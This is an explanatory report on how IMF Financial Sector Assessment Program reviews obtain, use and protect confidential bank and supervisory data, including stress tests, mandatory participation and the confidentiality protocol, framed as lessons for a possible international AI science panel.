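# How IMF Financial Sector Assessments Use Confidential National Data, and What This Suggests for an International AI Science Panel

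## What the assessments are and which countries must take part

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of about 190 member countries that monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble. Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development, have reviewed countries' financial systems under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). In each review, a visiting team examines one country's banks, insurers and markets, and the officials who oversee them, then reports its findings. A single review is also called an FSAP.

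Much of the team's evidence is confidential, and the IMF publishes its main report only if the country agrees. An international scientific panel on AI would face a similar problem. It would inform governments and the public about AI's capabilities and risks, but private companies hold most of the evidence it would need. The FSAP offers more than 25 years of experience in making assessments with confidential data.

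### What a bank supervisor knows

Anyone can read a bank's published accounts, which give totals for loans, deposits, profits and capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first). The bank's supervisor, a public agency that is often part of the central bank, can also use legal powers to find out who the largest borrowers are, how many have fallen behind on payments and how fast the big depositors could withdraw their money. It also has reports from its inspectors, who have gone through the bank's files. Supervisors keep most of these supervisory data confidential, partly because a rumour about one weak bank can start a run on it.

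Details that published totals leave out, such as who a bank's borrowers are, can change the assessment of that bank. Two banks could publish identical totals even though one has lent to fifty thousand households across a country and the other mostly to four property developers in one city. A fall in that city's property prices might barely affect the first bank but cause the second to fail.

Reviewers measure that difference with a stress test, which calculates how much capital or cash banks would have left after a severe but plausible shock. A rough version is possible from outside. The IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review*, a staff study of how the programme was working, describes one tool that uses the published accounts of individual banks in about 30 jurisdictions (the IMF's word, since some places it reviews, such as Hong Kong, are not countries). A simpler tool, then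 in development, would use national totals to cover more than 100 jurisdictions. Staff meant both for routine monitoring. They also warned that the standard indicators for a whole banking system miss weaknesses elsewhere in the economy and cannot replace a stress test.

Supervisors with all the data can run their own stress tests, and many do. An outside team adds the judgement of people who did not write the rules or license the banks. It also gives other governments some assurance about a financial system whose failure could affect them. When the IMF surveyed national authorities (a country's finance ministry, central bank and financial supervisors), they said the assessment's independence was among the things they valued most. This is some evidence of demand for outside assessments, although the officials were answering the institution that reviews them.

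### How the programme began and who does what

The IMF and the World Bank set up the programme after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. By the end of 2020 IMF staff had completed 373 assessments, covering 157 member countries that together held 99.7 per cent of the world's financial assets. In the years before the 2021 review the IMF carried out 12 to 14 assessments a year, at a cost of about 3 per cent of its direct spending.

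The IMF assesses advanced economies on its own, and developing and emerging economies jointly with the World Bank. Since a review in 2009, the IMF has been responsible for the stability part of the joint assessments and the Bank for the development part. According to the IMF's question-and-answer page, *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, the stability part covers near-term threats and the country's ability to handle them, while the development part covers slower-moving issues, such as missing financial infrastructure or the effect of an underdeveloped financial sector on growth.

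The two parts can happen years apart. In Azerbaijan, the World Bank did the development part in 2022 and the IMF scheduled the stability part for 2025, according to the IMF's current web page, *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*.

### The three pillars

IMF teams organise the stability part around three pillars: risk analysis, oversight and financial safety nets.

In the risk analysis, the team works out which shocks threaten the financial system, how likely they are and how much damage they would do. Stress tests are central to this work. For France's 2025 review, the IMF planned solvency and liquidity tests of the seven largest banks. A solvency test measures whether a bank's capital would absorb the losses from a shock, and a liquidity test measures whether its cash would last if depositors and lenders withdrew their money. Teams also trace how problems spread from one institution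 to another. The IMF's *Portugal: Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (2026) examines these links along with solvency, liquidity and weak sectors.

Oversight means the rules and the people who apply them. The team may grade a country's supervisors against an international standard, such as the Basel Core Principles for banking supervision. Shortly after Credit Suisse collapsed, the IMF planned to examine Swiss bank supervision against those principles. Full grading takes a lot of work, and by the 2021 review the average FSAP included only about one such exercise.

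Safety nets are the arrangements for handling a bank failure. They consist of emergency loans from the central bank, deposit insurance, and legal powers to close or restructure a bank in an orderly way. After Canada's review, the IMF (2025) recommended more uniform deposit insurance across the country's jurisdictions and a stronger framework for winding up insurers.

The pillars differ in how much confidential data they need. Stress tests need figures for each bank. A team judging oversight may read samples of inspectors' reports on individual banks. The work on safety nets probably relies more on laws, plans and interviews.

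### One review from scoping to the Board

An FSAP begins with scoping, when IMF staff consult the authorities and choose which risks and institutions to examine. Between 2014 and 2019, countries that volunteered waited an average of about 12 months from their formal request to the start of scoping, partly because the IMF had to assemble a team and fit the review around its other work with the country.

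At least two months before the main visit, the team sends questionnaires about financial stability, any standards it will assess, and data, including the bank-level data for stress tests. The authorities should reply at least a month before the team arrives. They commonly supply balance sheets, liquidity figures and supervisory data for each bank, along with a sample of examination reports, and sometimes data on official reserves. The IMF advises them to set up a secretariat, with a coordinator from each agency, to handle the requests and replies.

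A visit, or mission, lasts about two weeks. A first FSAP usually takes two missions, and later FSAPs usually take one. The core IMF team has a mission chief and at least four or five others. When the World Bank takes part, it sends roughly as many people. The teams meet officials, banks, other market participants and trade associations. They get confidential figures on individual banks from the authorities, who already have them, and do not ask for proprietary or business-sensitive information in their other meetings.

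The team and its colleagues then produce several documents for different readers:

| Document | Main reader | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Aide-mémoire: summary of findings and recommendations, which the team leaves behind after the last mission | The authorities | The authorities may comment; neither they nor the IMF may publish it |
| Technical note: detailed paper on one subject | The authorities, and the public if the country agrees | The authorities may comment |
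| Detailed assessment report: how far the country meets an international standard | The authorities, and the public if the country agrees | The authorities may comment |
| Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA): summary of the stability findings | The IMF's Executive Board, and the public if the country agrees | The authorities do not comment before it goes to the Board |
| Financial Sector Assessment | The World Bank's Executive Board | Only where the Bank takes part |

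The authorities cannot soften the FSSA before it goes to the Executive Board, the 25 or so directors who represent the IMF's member countries. Afterwards, they can ask only for factual corrections. This protects the staff's independence but could leave the authorities without a voice, so the 2021 review proposed adding a short section on their views to each FSSA. Directors welcomed the proposal.

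Directors discuss the FSSA together with the staff report from the country's Article IV consultation, the regular economic review that every member must accept. The IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 21/46-1* (2022), from a meeting about the programme as a whole, illustrate how the Board works through staff papers, written statements from directors, staff answers to technical questions, and a summing up by the chair. When the Board discusses a country, the summing up goes to that country's authorities. FSAP recommendations are only advice, but later Article IV teams and the next FSAP team must report to the Board on whether the country followed them.

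Portugal's recent review shows how long the final stage can take. The IMF's *Portugal: Financial System Stability Assessment* (2026) is dated 15 May and came out in June. The technical note on systemic risk followed in late July.

### From voluntary to required

Participation in the programme was voluntary for its first decade, and the United States had not completed an FSAP when the 2008 crisis began there. In September 2010 the Executive Board made stability assessments a required part of Article IV consultations for jurisdictions with "systemically important financial sectors", meaning sectors large and connected enough to spread their troubles abroad. The first list had 25 jurisdictions, each due for an assessment every five years. Only the stability assessment is required, so a country can still choose whether its FSAP includes a formal assessment against international standards.

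According to the IMF, this step created no new legal obligation. Members already had a duty to consult the IMF about how they meet their commitments under Article IV of its founding treaty. A stability assessment helps the IMF judge whether members meet those commitments, so on this reading the Board had only spelled out what consultation involves for certain members. This argument meant that the IMF did not have to amend the treaty. It also means that the duty to take part in an assessment goes no further than the duty to consult.

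Staff drew up the 2010 list from an index of size and interconnectedness. In 2013 they changed to a network method, because the first round of reviews and the debt crisis in Europe had shown how much connections between financial systems mattered. They link jurisdictions by cross-border bank claims, holdings of shares, holdings of debt and the tendency of share prices to move together. They then discard links below a threshold and look for overlapping groups whose members all connect to each other. The new method added Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland to the list, for a total of 29 jurisdictions.

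In 2021 staff applied the method with two sets of thresholds. The stricter set, which kept bank-claim links above 1.75 per cent and debt and equity links above 1.50 per cent, yielded 32 jurisdictions. Lower cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.60 per cent brought in another 15, which staff proposed to assess half as often. The Board accepted the expanded list of 47:

| Interval | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Every five years (32) | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Korea, Luxembourg, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
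| Every ten years (15) | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Malaysia, New Zealand, Peru, Philippines, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |

(The IMF's question-and-answer page gives 33 and 15, which add up to 48, not 47.) Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia were new to the five-year group, while Poland moved to the ten-year group. Little changed for Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which, like South Africa, had already been having FSAPs every five years because the G20 governments had promised to do so.

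Euro area countries have handed much of their bank supervision to common European bodies, which are not IMF members. The IMF therefore assesses those bodies as well as the individual countries, and tries not to duplicate work between the two sets of assessments.

The selection method measures how far trouble would spread from a jurisdiction, not how likely trouble is. Staff defended this in 2021 on three grounds: an FSAP takes too long to prepare for the list to follow the financial cycle, frequent changes would be hard to manage, and a public label of "high cyclical risk" could frighten markets. As a result, a small country with fragile banks may never have to take part. The IMF partly compensates by giving weight to financial vulnerability when it decides which volunteers to take first. Of the 71 assessments it completed between the 2014 and 2021 reviews, 39 were voluntary.

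The IMF's July 2025 press release on Canada still gave the number of countries that must take part as 47, and the programme's web page, updated in July 2026, keeps the five- and ten-year intervals. Both could change, and the IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up—2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021) records that a few directors noted that IMF policy requires periodic review of the list and the intervals. A new review of the whole programme was due in 2026, according to the annual report of the ONBC, the office of the Nordic and Baltic countries at the IMF. Under the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program of the Executive Board* (2026), the Board is due to conclude that review between May 2026 and April 2027.

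### When a required assessment is late

Under a 2012 framework, the IMF deals with long delays by publishing a list of members whose Article IV consultation or required stability assessment is more than 18 months late, counting from the due date plus any grace period.

No stability assessment was that late on 31 July 2025, the cut-off date for the list that the IMF (2025) published that August. The lists for March 2016 and May 2017 had none either. All 13 countries on the 2025 list were there because their Article IV consultations were late. Venezuela was 223 months behind, followed by Syria (158), Yemen (95), Iran (61), Belarus (52), Eritrea (45), Russia and Tunisia (39 each), Myanmar (38), Sudan (34), Afghanistan (31), Liberia (20) and Senegal (18). Staff attributed six of these delays to politics or security, and those of Iran and Tunisia to requests from the authorities.

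In February 2026, the IMF added Argentina to its list and removed Liberia, again because of Article IV consultations. It has since issued the missing report, *Argentina: 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). The IMF (2026) mentions only late Article IV consultations in its summary of the latest list, which runs to 30 June 2026. Sudan's was still among them, according to Channel Africa's *Sudan remains on IMF delayed consultation list amid ongoing instability*.

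The lists suggest a very good record on the required assessments, but the evidence is weak. Russia belongs to the five-year group and was more than three years behind with its Article IV consultation in July 2025, yet it had no overdue stability assessment by the IMF's count. The 2025 list gives no due dates for stability assessments, so a reader cannot tell whether every jurisdiction took part on time or whether some deadlines were generous.

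### Three separate decisions

The Board's 2010 decision requires the jurisdictions on the list to have the review, but they still choose which data to share and whether to let the IMF publish the results. Other countries can also choose whether to have the review.

National authorities that accept an IMF team do not have to give it every file. The IMF's founding treaty limits what it can demand about individual firms, so authorities share bank-level data by agreement. The 2021 review found that virtually all of them shared confidential supervisory data for bank stress tests. Some allow only limited access in a data room, which adds to the cost of the assessment, and few let teams work with records of individual transactions. An IMF team will also sign a confidentiality protocol if the authorities ask for one, which suggests that they have a choice about sharing the data.

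Whether a review is required or voluntary, the country may refuse to let the IMF publish the FSSA, though the IMF presumes that it will agree. Publishing technical notes and detailed assessment reports is also voluntary, according to the IMF's page for these documents. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) sets out the current procedures. Publication rates rose in every income group after 2009, so at least some countries must have withheld their reports in earlier years.

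A jurisdiction in the five-year group could therefore meet the requirement to take part by hosting its FSAP on time, even if it gave the team only a narrow set of figures and kept the FSSA private. Uzbekistan, which asked for its first FSAP, was free to share and publish as much as it liked. The Executive Board gets a weaker assessment when the authorities hold back data. If they refuse publication, the Board can still read the full FSSA, but depositors and investors cannot.

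## Getting access to supervisory and bank data

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), the current text of its 1944 founding treaty, requires members to supply economic information when the IMF asks for it. But they need not give information "in such detail that the affairs of individuals or corporations are disclosed". Banks and many of their largest borrowers are corporations, so the exemption covers most of what makes supervisory data useful.

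### What the treaty leaves open

Under the same section, members still promise to provide information that is as detailed and accurate as is practicable, and to avoid mere estimates where they can. The IMF may also arrange to get further information by agreement. A country that keeps its banks' figures to itself therefore still owes the IMF good national totals, and a country that wants to share more may do so as far as the treaty is concerned.

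National law can be stricter. Under the statute on US membership in the IMF, the president can require any person to supply data that the IMF has requested, but the government may not pass on those data in enough detail to reveal the person's affairs. This ban covers only data collected under that power. US bank supervisors collect their data under other laws, which have their own secrecy rules. So when authorities tell an IMF team that the law prevents them from sharing data, whether it does depends largely on which law they mean.

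A good stress test needs data on how likely each bank's loans are to default, how much the bank would lose on those that do, what collateral it holds and how much it has lent to other banks. According to the IMF's *Review of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2014), most authorities gave teams such data, but some did not, citing legal constraints or other reasons.

The national authorities and the IMF team have to agree which banks to include, how much detail to provide on each, whether the figures may leave the supervisor's building, and whose staff will do the calculations. The stress test method also depends on the kind of data available. Where regulators let large banks estimate the chance that a borrower will default, the team can base its test on those estimates. Elsewhere, it may have to use the share of loans that have already gone bad. IMF staff therefore choose the method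 for each country during scoping, once they know the main risks and which data exist.

The IMF has little to bargain with, since even a required assessment goes ahead without bank-level data. It can offer a better assessment, and the authorities do seem to want one. In 2019, 28 per cent of respondents to an IMF survey wanted the programme to put more resources into risk analysis. When the IMF asked again in 2020, during the pandemic, 63 per cent did.

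### Five routes to the evidence

In a top-down stress test, one team applies one model to every bank. In a bottom-up test, each bank calculates its own losses under a common scenario. The choice affects the quality of the results and determines who has to share data. A top-down test requires someone to collect figures from all the banks, while a bottom-up test can let each bank keep its detailed records and send out only its results.

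Between them, these two kinds of test give a team five routes to the evidence:

| Route | Who sees the detailed figures | Who does the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | Anyone, but with little detail | The IMF team |
| Supervisory data handed to the team | The supervisor and the team | The IMF team |
| Supervisory data in a data room | The supervisor, and the team while it is on the premises | The IMF team |
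| The IMF's code, run on data the authorities keep | The supervisor | The authorities, using the IMF's method |
| Tests by the banks themselves | Each bank, for its own business | Each bank, using a common scenario |

**Published accounts** can be used without anyone's permission. The team controls the whole calculation, and an outsider with the same accounts could repeat it. But accounts seldom show how likely different kinds of loan are to default, or which banks have lent to each other. In an FSAP, they are mostly a fallback, and the 2014 review accepted that tests on public data have less reach and depth.

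**When the supervisor hands over its data**, the IMF team has the most control. Its analysts can compare banks, question odd figures, change assumptions and rerun the stress test the same afternoon. But they still cannot tell whether the figures are right. Suppose a property developer has stopped selling flats and pays its interest only because the bank keeps lending it more. If the bank reports the loan as sound and the supervisor accepts this, the IMF's model will treat it as sound too.

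Full access gives the IMF the same information about a bank that its supervisor has, including any mistakes in it. IMF staff acknowledged in 2014 that even teams with full access usually could not check whether loan classifications reflected what the loans were worth, or whether banks had counted their capital properly. In a few cases, a team could document that supervisors were letting banks put off recognising losses, so it estimated the effect and adjusted the data. In most FSAPs, the team took the figures at face value. The European Central Bank and national supervisors were inspecting banks' loan books at the time, and staff noted that this work had shown that a country's practice could differ considerably from good practice.

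**A data room** is a secure place on the authorities' premises where the team can work with the data but not take it away. When the IMF reviewed its methods in 2021, many jurisdictions allowed access only through data rooms, including the European countries whose banks come under the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which the European Central Bank leads. The team can check as much as it could with its own copy, but only while it is there. An analyst who notices a strange result after flying home may need another trip or an official's help to explain it. IMF staff asked for remote electronic access instead.

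**Running the IMF's code on data the authorities keep** avoids the need for access. The team writes a program, officials run it on their own computers, and the team gets the results. By 2021 teams had occasionally done joint work of this kind. It was uncommon partly because the IMF had built its main stress-testing tools in Excel, and an analyst working in a spreadsheet needs to have the data in it. Staff thought that using programs could overcome many refusals to share data, but that the tools would then be harder to use for the economists who carry out Article IV consultations.

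In this case the team knows the method because it wrote it, and it can test the code on invented data beforehand. It then depends on the officials to enter complete and correct figures. If one bank appears to lose all its capital, the team cannot open that bank's records to see whether the bank is weak or someone misplaced a decimal point. It can ask the officials about the result and check whether the results are consistent with published totals.

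**Tests by the banks themselves** use the most detailed records. A bank knows its borrowers and contracts better than its supervisor does. But it also has an interest in a good result, and each bank makes its own assumptions, so two banks with similar loans may report different losses. A team can look for such differences or compare the banks' results with its own top-down test.

This route is useful when the supervisor does not have the information either. For Singapore's 2019 FSAP, banks described the cyberattacks they thought would hurt them most, estimated their losses and set out how they would respond. Insurers estimated what they would have to pay if attackers hit their ten largest policyholders. Some of those policies covered cyberattacks explicitly. Others, such as fire insurance, were not written with cyberattacks in mind but might still have to pay out. The insurers' losses looked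 manageable after reinsurance, but the insurers concluded that they needed to restrict the unintended cover. The exercise gave them a reason to look for a risk in their own contracts that an outside team working from supervisory returns would probably have missed.

These routes can be combined. The IMF noted in 2014 that teams in advanced economies often ran stress tests jointly with national supervisors, with each side doing the part it was better placed to do. Teams rarely did so in less developed countries, where a lack of reliable data or long records often limited the test to one shock at a time, such as a rise in interest rates.

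### The euro area and China in 2025

Two recent reviews show how much the results depend on the detail a team can get.

For the euro area's 2025 FSAP, the team ran a top-down stress test with data up to the end of 2024, as the IMF's *Technical Note on Stress Testing the Banking Sector* (2025) explains. The test used two three-year scenarios, one in which geopolitical tensions escalate and the other with a deep and widespread recession. In the results, only a few banks would fall below their capital requirements, though many more would use up part of the capital they hold above those requirements.

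The liquidity results were more detailed. In scenarios with large deposit withdrawals, 10 per cent of banks would run out of cash and assets they could quickly turn into cash within a month. Several large banks would run short of dollars in the first week, by about 0.5 per cent of their total assets. The team also mapped lending between banks to see how far one bank's failure could damage others. It could not have produced these findings from annual accounts alone, because they do not show how many dollars a bank has to pay out next week or which other banks owe it money.

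In China, the team got some confidential data, but not enough to follow the risk it was most worried about. It visited four times between July 2023 and September 2024. In the IMF's *People's Republic of China Financial Sector Assessment Program Financial System Stability Assessment* (2025), the team thanked the authorities for having "persevered" in providing confidential supervisory data that gave it unique insights. The word "persevered" suggests that providing the data took some effort.

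The team tested the 55 largest banks, six of which held about 42 per cent of the banking system's assets. As a group, the 55 banks would stay above the minimum capital ratios even in a severe downturn, but several individual banks would fall below them by amounts the team considered manageable. The team judged smaller banks to be more vulnerable than large ones, and a sample of the largest banks is not well suited to identifying vulnerable small banks.

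The team's greatest concerns included local government financing vehicles, which are state-owned companies that borrow to pay for roads, other public works and commercial projects. At the end of 2023 their debt was about 46 per cent of China's GDP, and banks held three-quarters of it. Many of the companies also issue bonds, so a commercial database has figures on them. The team used a sample of about 3,700 companies and estimated that between 39 and 46 per cent of the debt needed restructuring before the borrowers could service it.

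The team learned a good deal about the borrowers from public data, but the data did not show which banks had lent to them, and the team had no figures on how this exposure was spread across the banks. The authorities also did not provide a single official breakdown of bank lending by type of corporate borrower. With only a national total, a team can estimate an average loss per bank, but it cannot tell whether a hundred banks would each lose a little or ten banks in poor provinces would fail.

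The IMF disclosed in the executive summary that its team did not get granular data on many key balance sheet items and exposures, which limited the scope and depth of its assessment of systemic risk. It suggested that the authorities do the more detailed analysis themselves with their non-public data. It also recommended that they publish more detailed figures on each bank's capital, loan quality, profits and liquidity, which would reduce the amount of data the next team needs permission to use.

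### Data that one supervisor cannot release

Even a willing supervisor may be unable to give a team what it needs, because other people have a say over the data.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, collects figures on lending across borders. The country totals that group banks by the location of their headquarters are public. With the national authorities' permission, some FSAP teams have also used figures that group banks by the location of their offices, which matters for financial centres with many foreign branches. The most useful data show the links between individual banks of global importance, and the BIS tightly restricts access to these, even among its own staff. A data hub for these banks opened in 2013, and in 2014 the IMF hoped its teams could get access to it. In 2021 the IMF was still describing what teams could do if they had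 access. To get data that cover institutions in several jurisdictions, it would need permission from every one of them.

It is also hard to get data from clearing houses and other firms that process financial trades. Their records cover everyone who trades in a market, including hedge funds that report little to any supervisor. But many of these firms are private companies, and they usually share data only with the agencies that supervise them or with agencies responsible for some of the institutions or assets involved. During Europe's debt crisis, the Bank of Italy used records from an American firm, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, to follow trading in insurance against an Italian government default. It could see trades in insurance against other governments' defaults only where Italian institutions held the positions. Since even a central bank had such limited access, it is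 not surprising that the IMF rarely gets this data at all.

The team for France's 2019 FSAP ran into the problem within one country. It tried to map the connections between banks, insurers and investment funds from the securities each held. Different agencies supervised the data sources, and each had its own confidentiality rules and way of organising the figures. IMF staff found the data extremely hard to manage, even though the authorities were willing. This matters because about six in ten authorities in the 2020 survey chose the links between institutions as a subject for future FSAPs.

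Records of cyberattacks can be even harder to get. A team may need a national security clearance, which goes well beyond the confidentiality agreements it normally signs. Countries may also want a say in whether the team studies newer risks at all. When the Board discussed the programme in 2021, the American representative strongly supported work on climate risk in FSAPs but wanted it to remain voluntary, according to the IMF minutes.

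Some data do not exist. The G20 governments have worked since the 2008 crisis to fill gaps in financial statistics, but in 2020 the figures were still incomplete on commercial property prices and on the risks that insurers pose to the wider financial system. Coverage was worst for financial technology, where many firms and services were new and unregulated. In these cases the IMF can only help authorities start collecting the data. Its statisticians do this, sometimes with its computer specialists, but the results may come too late for the FSAP.

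### How access has changed since 2014

In 2014 access was common but far from universal. Several authorities, especially in advanced economies, did not share non-public data on individual institutions. This seems surprising, since advanced economies have the largest banks and their supervisors usually hold the best data. But these countries may also have stricter secrecy laws, and their supervisors, who often run elaborate stress tests themselves, may see less need for another.

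The 2021 review found that the share of jurisdictions giving teams confidential supervisory data for their calculations rose from 75 per cent in the first round of required assessments to 97 per cent in the latest. With 29 jurisdictions then on the list, that means all but about one. Every country that had volunteered for a stability assessment in the previous five years had also shared at least some confidential data.

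These figures count the countries that shared any data, regardless of how much. IMF staff acknowledged that breadth and quality varied among the volunteers, and many of the jurisdictions behind the 97 per cent let staff see their data only in a data room. China's 2025 review would count as a success on this measure, since the authorities did supply confidential data. The trend is still good news for the IMF, because it happened without any new legal power. It also suggests that authorities have become more comfortable with the IMF's safeguards, although their peers' habit of sharing may have mattered as much.

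The IMF's praise for countries' cooperation is a poor guide to whether they shared confidential data. In 2014 the IMF described cooperation as excellent in all the required assessments it had carried out since 2010. Yet according to figures it gave in 2021, about a quarter of jurisdictions in the first round had not shared confidential supervisory data. Both statements can be true, since officials can give assessors plenty of their time without sharing confidential files.

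In 2014 IMF staff asked the Executive Board to agree that more systematic data-sharing, still on a voluntary basis, was important to the programme. In 2021 they went further and sought the Board's support in encouraging national supervisors to share data with FSAP teams as standard practice. Directors represent the governments whose agencies hold the data, so they are well placed to encourage sharing but may not be eager to press for it. The chair's summing up of the 2021 meeting, in the IMF minutes, records that directors emphasised continued efforts "to ease data constraints", but it does not mention making data-sharing standard practice.

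### What a team does when the authorities refuse

A team that cannot get supervisory data falls back on published accounts, the authorities' own stress tests, or both. It can also try to infer the missing information from market prices. If the share prices of two banks tend to plunge together, for instance, investors may believe that the banks are exposed to each other or to the same borrowers. The IMF has developed several models that work this way, but they require banks whose shares or debt trade regularly, which rules out many banks in many countries. The measured connections also become unstable in a crisis, when the team most needs them.

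The authorities' analysts have all the data, but relying on their tests makes an FSAP less independent of the authorities it is supposed to judge. If the supervisor has overlooked a risk, its stress test will probably leave that risk out, and an IMF team that reports the result will repeat the omission. The 2014 review accepted that relying on public data or on the authorities' tests limits the staff's ability to reach an independent view.

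The United Kingdom's representative, Mr Ronicle, defended the IMF's separate tests at the 2021 meeting. He conceded that they could look duplicative and were a burden, particularly for countries such as his own that host the largest financial centres. But he thought they were worth it because the 2008 crisis had caught everyone "asleep at the wheel". His argument carries some weight because Britain has one of the world's most capable financial supervisors and would bear more of the burden than most countries.

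Readers of the published report need to know which of these routes the team took, because a reassuring statement about a country's banks means less if it is based on public accounts than on full supervisory data. In 2014 IMF staff found that FSSAs did not always point out such differences between countries, or gaps in a country's data, and that they hardly ever discussed the risk that the reported figures were wrong.

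Since 2011, every FSSA had included a table of the models and assumptions behind its stress tests, from which a specialist could learn a good deal. Other readers were more likely to see the standard disclaimer at the front that FSAPs do not cover risks such as fraud, legal risk and operational risk (losses from failed systems or procedures). Staff thought the disclaimer was inadequate and proposed to expand it. They wanted FSSAs to describe the team's access to data more candidly, partly so that readers could compare countries and partly to protect the IMF's reputation if a financial system got into trouble soon after a review.

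The IMF report on China shows an improvement in one respect, because its executive summary makes clear that the team lacked important data. However, the disclaimer at the front is word for word the one that staff had called inadequate eleven years earlier. The press release reports that the stress tests broadly reassured directors, who also saw a need for better and more accessible data, but it does not mention that the team lacked some of the data.

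## Keeping the data confidential

A supervisor that gives an IMF team access to its files is sharing figures that could start a bank run or let a trader profit. In return it gets a promise of confidentiality, on terms that mostly date from the programme's first year. IMF and World Bank staff set out these terms in the IMF's *Confidentiality Protocol*, dated 15 March 2000, which the IMF still printed in the 2023 edition of its selected decisions. They hoped it would make banks and public agencies comfortable sharing market-sensitive information. The protocol contains only the two institutions' existing rules, gathered so that outsiders could read them in one place. The authorities get a copy before the first mission, and banks taking part in the review can ask for one.

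### Three classes of information

Under the protocol, sensitive information falls into one of three classes:

| Class | Who may see it | How staff handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly confidential | The team leader and deputy; team members working directly on the subject; their immediate managers, if they need it to do their job; the heads of the IMF and World Bank or their representatives | Mark every page, lock it away, record it in a control log, and send it in two envelopes (the outer one unmarked) or as a protected file |
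| Confidential | The whole team; their immediate managers and department heads; the officials responsible for the country at both institutions; the two heads or their representatives | Mark the cover and first page, and keep it out of other people's sight |
| For official use only | Staff generally, and normally certain other international organisations | Mark the cover and first page, and keep it from the public |

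Anyone else who wants to see material in the two stricter classes needs the agreement of both the provider and the team leader or deputy. The provider is whoever has the right to restrict the material's disclosure, usually a supervisor, though it can be a bank. The rule is looser for confidential material within a single office, where staff may pass it to a colleague who needs it as long as they warn the colleague that it is confidential. Control logs apply only to the strictest class. After a leak, they would show who had the document but not who had heard about it in conversation.

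The team leader chooses the class in consultation with the provider, and should pick the lowest one that gives enough protection. The drafters expected to use "strictly confidential" sparingly, but in a later handbook the IMF and the World Bank made it compulsory for stress test results, information on specific institutions and anything highly market-sensitive. Stability assessments depend on these data, so the strictest class is unlikely to be rare in practice. The provider cannot veto the leader's choice, but authorities that dislike it can still withhold the data.

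A document that quotes classified information has the same classification as its most sensitive item, so a two-page memo with one bank's stress test result needs the same protection as the supervisor's original file. IMF and World Bank staff normally review FSAP documents before they go out, but according to the handbook, only people the protocol allows can review strictly confidential material. Many of the colleagues who check a team's conclusions therefore cannot check the bank-level figures behind them.

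Confidential information can also become less sensitive over time. A bank's loan losses, for example, are much less sensitive once the bank has published them. When staff receive information in one of the two stricter classes, they must try in good faith to agree with the provider on when, or under what conditions, it can move to a lower one. The protocol sets no default date if they fail to agree, so the information presumably stays in its original class.

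### Consultants and the penalties for a leak

FSAP teams borrow specialists from dozens of central banks and supervisory agencies, and may also hire from the private sector. A consultant could read a bank's files and soon after return to a job supervising or advising its competitors. Before the first mission, the team leader must therefore consult the authorities about any proposed consultant and take account of their concerns about data security. The same applies to anyone who joins later. The protocol does not give the authorities a formal right to reject someone, but they might be less willing to share data if the leader ignored their objections.

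Unless the contract already contains the same terms, the consultant then signs a letter confirming that they have received the protocol and will not disclose sensitive information or use it for private advantage. These duties continue after the job ends and lapse only for information that the institutions later declassify for public use.

If a consultant breaks the agreement, the institution that holds the contract handles the breach under its own rules. Staff members face their employer's internal procedures. IMF investigators look into misconduct that includes unauthorised public statements and publications, according to the IMF web page *Office of Internal Investigations*. The office does not investigate the Managing Director, the executive directors, or the directors' alternates and advisers. Directors have a separate code of conduct, which requires them to protect confidential information.

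The protocol sets no fixed penalty for a breach and offers no compensation to a bank damaged by a leak. It gives no outside body a role in judging a breach and does not require the IMF to tell the data provider that one has happened. The protocol leaves enforcement to the IMF, whose own people would have caused the leak. The IMF has a good reason to prevent leaks, since countries could stop sharing their data, but for the same reason it may prefer not to publicise one.

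### What the IMF offers instead of a contract

A supervisor's lawyers may want a confidentiality agreement before they release anything. IMF staff are generally not allowed to sign one, according to *The Fund's Framework for the Treatment of Confidential Information*, the IMF's two-page summary of its rules. The IMF instead offers a "comfort letter" explaining how it treats confidential information. This policy keeps the rules the same for every member and prevents a team from promising more secrecy than the IMF allows. The letter probably protects the supervisor less than a contract would, because it describes rules that the IMF wrote and can change.

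This is hard to reconcile with the fact that FSAP teams will sign a confidentiality protocol if the authorities ask. But the word "generally" allows exceptions, and the protocol may only repeat the standard terms.

The treaty gives stronger protection against the courts, because Article IX, Section 5 makes the IMF's archives inviolable. In its 2026 guidance, the IMF applies this to all its non-public documents, including copies held by governments or other outsiders, and to the non-public documents it receives. If a failed bank's shareholders sue and subpoena the FSAP team's working papers, the IMF can refuse to produce them. The IMF would release a document written by someone else only with the author's approval. None of this stops a hacker or a disgruntled official, and the supervisor's own records are still subject to national law.

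The IMF also treats information as confidential if staff and the provider had an understanding, stated or implied, that it would not be shared further without the provider's consent. To decide whether there was such an understanding, staff consider the circumstances and the kind of information involved. If a central banker mentions a bank's hidden losses over lunch without saying they are confidential, the information is probably still protected. *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes*, an IMF guidance note from January 2026, left this framework unchanged.

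### What staff must tell the Executive Board

Sharing confidential data with the Board is risky because some directors represent governments whose banks compete with the ones under review, and individually authorised officials in member countries can use the secure platform where directors read confidential material. But directors cannot do their job if staff withhold essential facts.

Staff may promise to keep information from the public, but they cannot promise to keep three kinds from the Board. The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* lists them: information that members must report under the treaty, information that a Board policy requires staff to disclose (such as confidential side letters from borrowing governments), and information that is critical for the Board to carry out its responsibilities in a meaningful way. A single bank's figures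 normally fall outside the first group because the treaty exempts the affairs of corporations. They could fall into the third, which depends on management's judgement.

Staff generally do not have to tell the Board about detailed hypothetical plans that officials have discussed with them informally. This matters in an FSAP because the authorities might want to discuss with staff, but not the whole Board, how they would close a large bank.

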